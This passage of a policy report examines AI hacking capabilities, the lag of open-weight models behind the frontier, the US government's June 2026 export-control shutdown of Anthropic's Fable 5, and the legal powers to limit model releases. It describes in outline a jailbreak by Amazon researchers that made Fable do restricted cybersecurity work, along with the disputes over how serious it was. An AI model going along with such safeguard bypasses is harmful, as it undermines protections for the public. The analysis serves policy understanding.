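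It does show that a head start can work for an organisation like Mozilla, which has its own engineers and automatic updates. For volunteer projects, a longer delay would help only if more people were available to check findings and write patches. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When it widened the project in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

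### How soon attackers get an equal tool

Attackers can download open-weight models too, so the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long a head start can last. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. The average gap on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

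AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. The US testing centre CAISI also put GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities at about the level of Opus 4.6.

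Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it among the models Z.ai tried on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. That would suggest a shorter lag, but Z.ai ran the comparison and chose which models to include. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. Because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

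These lags may not apply to every new model. The closed models that AISI used for comparison came out before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those jumps, so a developer with an unusual breakthrough might stay ahead for longer. But open-weight models are cheaper to run, which can make up for some of the difference in ability where a failed attempt does the attacker no harm. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Claude.

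In the worked example, four months would be enough to patch 94% of systems if the patch were ready at once. By that measure, even the shorter lag gives well-run organisations time to protect themselves, but only if they start early. Foreign developers would keep working during a government review, so a review that kept everyone out of a new model for two months would use up half of a four-month lag before defenders could begin. However, if those developers are catching up partly through distillation, keeping a model from the general public could lengthen the lag.

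Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Writing a patch for one serious flaw takes about that long, so few users could have installed any resulting patches before the weights were public.

Others can also find individual flaws before they can match a whole model's abilities. Anthropic says that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so from January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure. VulnCheck's count supports the concern, with duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rising from 2 to 1,670 between September and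 November. A defender who has known about a flaw for months may therefore have much less time left than the lag between models suggests.

### Do limits hurt defenders?

Many security professionals think limits do more harm than good, because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. On 14 June 2026, two days after the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a group of them published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, led the group. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the directive that had caused the shutdown.

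*Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, said that more than 100 signatories believed the directive could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the number had risen to nearly 150. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". He and others feared that American companies would stop building tools to find and repair flaws.

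Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, made the argument about marginal risk to SC Media. He said defenders should assume that their adversaries already have frontier models or earlier ones that are almost as powerful, and that attackers do not follow the rules that bind defenders. The lag figures partly support him. Attackers can download capable models, but in October the best of these were still months behind on cyber tasks. His argument is stronger for old, unpatched flaws, which weaker models can exploit, than for flaws that only the newest models can find.

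The reply is that developers can restrict a model without shutting defenders out. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access:

- Defense is for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
- Red Team adds authorised trial attacks and is open only to organisations.
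- Specialized has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight control. Anthropic vets these members together with the US government.

Vetted access probably preserves most of the benefit of using the model to find flaws. A few organisations maintain software that a very large number of people use, so a fix by Mozilla protects Firefox users who don't have access to Mythos. Glasswing's partners also found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, so giving many more people access to search for flaws would have added little in the short term. The June directive was different because it led Anthropic to cut off vetted partners as well. Defenders lost the model while attackers kept the tools they already had, so the letter is a much more convincing objection to a complete shutdown than to trusted access.

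Vetting works less well for people who need help quickly or have not already been approved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The think tank campaigns for more American open-weight models, and the incident suits its case, but it does show a real weakness in vetting, because a defender in the middle of an attack cannot wait for approval. Small companies and volunteers may also not know they need access until someone has attacked them, and a rule that admits only US organisations would exclude foreign maintainers whose software Americans use. Developers could reduce the problem by approving emergency response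 teams in advance and letting them work for any victim who calls.

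## What happened when the government had Fable 5 withdrawn?

In June 2026, the US government used export controls for the first time to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a test by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The government and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

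### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, though the company expected people to find narrow ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had told the government about the launch date several times and heard no objection.

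Officials already distrusted Anthropic over its earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government approved 111 organisations for access to that model, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. *The Washington Post* reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

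Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. It is unclear who initiated the test, since a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

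An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and gave no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Some later accounts, including the US law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter. In Axios' more detailed chronology, the government set the deadline in the phone call, and it had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

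In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that a transaction immediately requires an export licence. Lawyers disagree about whether export-control law covers a model that customers use over the internet.

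The order covered foreigners inside the United States because the law treats giving them controlled technology as an export, known as a deemed export. It therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. The company could not check users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Talks on Monday, 15 June, ended without a deal, and officials still believed that users could disable some of Fable's safeguards, according to a WIRED report excerpted in the University of Georgia's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible with current methods. By 18 June, Politico was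 reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included a common way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations and agencies to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks". In export control, diversion is when technology reaches someone who was not supposed to have it. Concern about diversion may explain why Mythos came back before Fable despite its weaker safeguards, since the government knew who would be using Mythos.

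Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. Spencer Fane counts 18 days from the letter to its withdrawal. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts 19 because it includes the time until Fable came back.

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's account of events on X that weekend. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's. Unnamed officials and people close to the company made further claims in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

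| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Sacks | It was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| Could other models do the same? | No other model on the market had reached Mythos' level, an official told Axios | GPT-5.5 and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak |
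| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and he refused | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue, a source close to it told Axios |
| Did the government accept the launch? | Anthropic failed to honour the June executive order and knew that a jailbreak could happen | The government explicitly approved Fable's release |
| Why use export controls? | They were a last resort after hours of talks | The order was a misunderstanding, and the process was neither transparent nor fair |

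The claims about other models do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic agrees that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The dispute is about how much of that ability Amazon's method unlocked in Fable 5.

Both sides may also be partly right about the refusal. Anthropic did not comply with the request to withdraw Fable, and kept it online until the letter arrived. It also told officials that the jailbreak did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems, and they could reasonably have taken this as a refusal to fix anything. But if the company's first warning came with a 90-minute deadline and no technical details, it had little chance to offer a repair. The official's account of hours of talks earlier that Friday suggests Anthropic had longer, but does not establish what officials told the company about the flaw.

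An earlier dispute with the Pentagon raises doubts about the government's motive. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the administration had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Sacks and a White House official denied that the two disputes were connected. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, which gives their denial some support because it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. However, the government gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, not a request.

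### The evidence so far

Amazon's report, the government's risk assessment and records of the calls on 11 and 12 June had apparently not become public by mid-July. The report would show what Amazon's researchers asked Fable and what it answered, and an independent laboratory could then give other models the same tasks. The risk assessment would show whether officials knew of anything worse, and the call records would help settle what they asked Anthropic to do.

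Most of the available technical evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are correct, the jailbreak added little risk, which seriously weakens the administration's case. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. Its first statement, on 12 June, described only the discovery of flaws, not exploit code, which is a step closer to an attack.

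Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. She also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she is not simply speaking for Anthropic. But Anthropic chose to show her the report, and she has publicly called for an end to the controls.

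Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, a government body, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That would be useful support, but only Anthropic's account of the verdict is public. The verdict also would not settle the dispute, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one serious gap.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such access would be a stronger reason for urgency than a demonstration by friendly researchers. But the source offered no public proof, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks.

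### Questions from Congress

Four members of the House of Representatives asked for much of the missing evidence on 18 June. Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu are Democrats from California, and Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida are Republicans. Their letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026), contained 12 questions and requested a reply by 26 June. They asked:

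- which laws the department had relied on, and whether it had followed the required process;
- what facts showed an unacceptable risk that the models would serve a foreign military's intelligence work;
- who had evaluated the models, and whether other models had the same capability;
- when the government had first raised its concerns, and whether Anthropic had been able to respond;
- what would lead the department to lift the restriction, and who would decide.

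No written reply appears to be public. The closest thing to an answer came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He also said other departments had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it.

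Kessler's testimony identified a possible evaluator but did not reveal what the evaluation found. The evaluation's timing is also unclear. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter arrived on Friday afternoon, so any evaluation that began with his warning took about a day. An earlier evaluation would fit the report that the NSA was already pressing for controls, but the government would then need to explain why it allowed the launch, if Anthropic is right that it did. Since both Anthropic and Kessler point to CAISI, publishing its findings would do a lot to settle these questions.

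### The terms of the settlement

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, as Spencer Fane describes:

- to look for security risks proactively and address them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

The two sides negotiated the details privately. On the same day, Anthropic published more specific promises. It would give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It would tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its misuse reports before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. These promises help explain what the company meant by cooperation, but they may not be the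 full terms of its agreement with the Commerce Department.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government had reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but it lifted the controls without getting them. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

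Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to make future disputes easier to resolve. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models gave the same help. It might score higher on ease of discovery because, according to Anthropic, it mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Companies and officials could use the same scale and still disagree about which criterion matters most.

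Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter did not define what would count as a breach, and it did not promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal before the government reimposed the requirement.

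## Which existing laws could make a limit on release binding?

No federal agency has an explicit power to forbid the release of an AI model. Officials who want a binding limit must therefore use a law written for another purpose, such as controlling exports, imposing sanctions or buying equipment for the armed forces. So far they have used only export control to take a model out of service, in an order issued in June. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented because officials applied technology-transfer rules to people who merely used a product.

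### How export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a list of controlled items that shows which destinations require a licence for each item. It also restricts certain users and uses, such as foreign military intelligence, and those restrictions can apply to products that are not on the list.

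An exporter normally has to work out for itself whether a sale needs a licence. With an "is informed" letter, BIS can immediately tell a company that it needs one, without publishing the letter or asking for comments. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval to send these letters, S&P Global reports from Kessler's testimony. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

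A company that receives a letter has few ways to challenge it. The Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision in court. A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, but judges seldom accept the second claim unless the error is obvious. Negotiating is usually quicker than going to court. Wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible.

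The deemed-export rule, which extended the June order to foreigners inside the United States, applies to technology and source code (the human-readable form of a program). It treats sharing either with a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule does not cover sharing with them.

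### The legal grounds for the June letter

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "until further notice", according to the passage quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Such a licence covers the specific transaction an applicant describes, so it suits a shipment of machine tools better than an online service with customers worldwide.

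Lutnick cited two provisions. One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes in named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in those countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the law firm knows of no earlier case in which BIS used the provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

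The risk of borrowed accounts does not explain why the order covered all foreigners and no Americans. The government could argue that people would easily get around a limit on only the named countries by borrowing accounts, but a Chinese intelligence officer could borrow an American account as well as a Canadian one.

The other provision was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), under which the department can place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It has no list of countries, so it fits a worldwide order better. The statute also mentions one form of interim control, telling a person that a licence is required. However, it applies to technology the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. The four House members asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed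 that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

Each provision therefore lacks something the order needed. Section 744.22 allows BIS to act at once but covers particular countries, while section 4817 could cover the whole world but calls for officials to identify the technology first. Kessler's statement that no interagency review took place makes section 4817 look like a weak basis for the order, unless the government had already identified this kind of model without saying so.

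The letter also covered "in-country" transfers. In export law, the term means transferring an item to a new user or putting it to a new use within a foreign country, so including them gave Lutnick no power over American customers.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Both provisions apply only if there is an export. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the regulations deal mainly with a single transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, so a model that anyone can query at any time fits them awkwardly. BIS could try to control the weights, particular outputs, or access to the running model.

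Model weights are the easiest thing to control, because a company that sends them abroad has plainly exported something. For a model such as Fable, the weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary customers. It would apply to theft-prone transfers between data centres in different countries and to foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Rozenshtein warns that it could also keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problems that worried the government.

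**Outputs.** The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition, such as instructions for building controlled hacking software. Under this theory, there is no question that the user received something, because the user receives the answer. But the theory would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and most of what foreign customers ask for is harmless. Lutnick's letter did not mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

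**Access.** The June order treated use of the model itself as an export. That reading would give BIS the widest power, and it could also create duties for American businesses that build a model into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company might need to check the nationality of employees and contractors whose software sends requests to a restricted model in the background.

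In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues in the government's favor that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a leak should stop the exports first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it rests on the disputed premise that a customer who sends a question to a model receives an export.

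#### BIS's earlier position on cloud services

BIS had said for years that using software in the cloud is generally not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three of its advisory opinions:

- In 2009, BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled data and sends the data abroad.
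- In 2011, it advised that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it advised that letting people use a program in the cloud does not export the program, as long as they do not download it.

The 2014 opinion applies most closely to Fable, because customers use the model on Anthropic's servers and cannot download it. Each opinion deals with particular facts, so BIS could try to distinguish an AI model from older software. But all three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June, and many companies had relied on them.

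The rules on deemed exports create a further problem for the order. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so being able to see it is not enough. Someone who chats with Fable does not see its weights, design or source code. The rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

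The government's best answer to this is distillation, through which users may be able to copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exclude object code despite a similar risk of reverse engineering. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation copies what a model can do without revealing its internal design. The distillation argument could support limits on bulk use by suspected distillers, but it does little to show that a Canadian programmer who asks Fable to check some code has received an export.

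#### Published material

Software and technology that a developer has published without restrictions are generally outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review considers this exception a plausible defence for Anthropic because Fable was widely available. But Anthropic had given people access to the model without publishing the model itself. The exception fits open-weight models much better, and BIS has little legal power over weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download.

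#### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill to fill the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary decided that such use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. It was before the Senate Banking Committee in March, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June.

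The sponsors wanted mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres, but their wording could also cover a model running on American servers. It would also cover a foreign person in the United States who used the model from somewhere other than the data centre. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and users needed a licence.

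Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. If the bill passed, it would mostly settle the question for foreign users, but it would give BIS no new power over American users.

#### The 2025 control on weights

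BIS has put model weights on its control list once before. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly limited exports of advanced chips. The rule also added an entry for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it excluded open-weight models and did not treat a customer's use of a model as an export of the weights.

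Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so Lutnick had no working list entry for AI models to rely on when he wrote to Anthropic a year later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could create a new export-control entry for frontier models. The law firm Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for sensitive items that are not yet on the control list. A published entry would apply to every developer whose model met the same technical description, so companies would know in advance what worried the government. It would take longer to prepare than a letter to one company, and it would not settle whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

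### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

One of Anthropic's customers asked a court to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order.

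Legion argued in its complaint that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also claimed that no category on the control list covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (7 July 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane represented Legion, as it notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the firm's published analysis of the dispute comes from an opponent of the order.

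The government can often avoid a judgment by withdrawing a control. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023) records that officials in a dispute about files for 3D-printed guns argued there was nothing left to decide because the State Department no longer regulated the files. In the Anthropic case, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say that the original order had exceeded his powers, so BIS can try the same legal theory again.

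### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions involving foreign countries or foreign nationals after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury Department uses it for most economic sanctions. An order can take effect on the day the President signs it.

One advantage of the Act over export control is that the government does not have to show that anything was exported. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A President could therefore try to ban American companies from providing frontier models to named countries or organisations without deciding whether giving access counts as releasing technology.

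But the Act has an exemption for "informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it to block parts of President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A model's answers are often text, so a company could claim the same protection. The Treasury has traditionally limited the exemption to material that already exists, so the government could argue that it doesn't cover answers a model writes on request. No court has decided the question.

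Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order under the same emergency law that covers information technology from foreign adversaries. The order is better suited to imports. The government might use it to keep a Chinese model out of American networks, but it gives little support for barring an American company from serving Americans. A company can challenge orders under the emergency law in federal court, and the TikTok cases show that judges can act before a ban takes effect.

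### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence orders ahead of others. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The government can issue an order quickly, and a company can challenge the order in court on the grounds that it goes beyond the Act.

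Officials usually use the Act to get more of something. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models to the military without limits on their use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the same meeting, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. The judge later noted that these threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated it as a danger.

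The government might be able to use the allocation power to hold back a public release, for instance by reserving a model or the computers that run it for its own use. But the Act allows the President to control general distribution in the civilian market only if he finds that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without serious disruption. A model is hardly scarce in this sense, since a developer can run many copies, though the computing power needed to run it may be scarce. The government would also have to explain why defence required keeping the model from the public, when its real concern was misuse.

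Officials can also use the Defense Production Act to get information. President Biden invoked it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on the training and safety tests of very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a similar requirement, the government could learn that a dangerous model was coming, but officials would need another power to stop its release.

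### Supply-chain-risk designations and contract terms

The government has much more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. It can choose suppliers, set conditions in its contracts and, under two laws, exclude a supplier that poses a security risk. A developer that sells a lot to the government or to defence contractors may agree to limits that no agency could impose on it directly.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far the government can go when an AI company refuses its contract terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could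 do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March, he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both laws.

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, because the two laws have different routes of review. The results so far conflict.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national-security systems | Exclude a supplier from covered purchases of information technology |
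| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | Judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September |
| Main reason | Anthropic did not meet the definition of a risk, and officials had retaliated against its speech | Hegseth had acted reasonably and within his powers |

Lin found that the Pentagon had based its case on a four-page memorandum, written one business day after Hegseth announced his decision. The government had conceded that Anthropic's model was no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin also ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

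Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" one. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to include operating or controlling a system, whatever the supplier's motive. On that reading, a developer that insists on limits to how the military uses its model might count as a risk even if it means no harm.

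The courts disagreed about retaliation even though both considered the same dispute, so different wording does not explain their disagreement. Lin gave more weight to the officials' public attacks on Anthropic and to an email in which a senior official said, one day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Washington majority deferred more to the Pentagon's judgement. That court had already said in April, when it refused Anthropic's request for a temporary stay, that it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

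Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the dispute raised no broadly important legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

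These laws work quickly and can have a large financial effect, but neither lets officials forbid a sale to the public. The designations took effect as soon as Anthropic received them, although Lin temporarily blocked one within weeks. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon used the laws after Anthropic refused to allow more uses of its models, not to limit a release. A contract could require a developer to delay a public release, but the developer could turn down the contract.

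### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to limit speech, especially through prior restraints, which require people to get permission before they publish. Two 1990s cases about encryption software are the closest precedents for an export control on a model.

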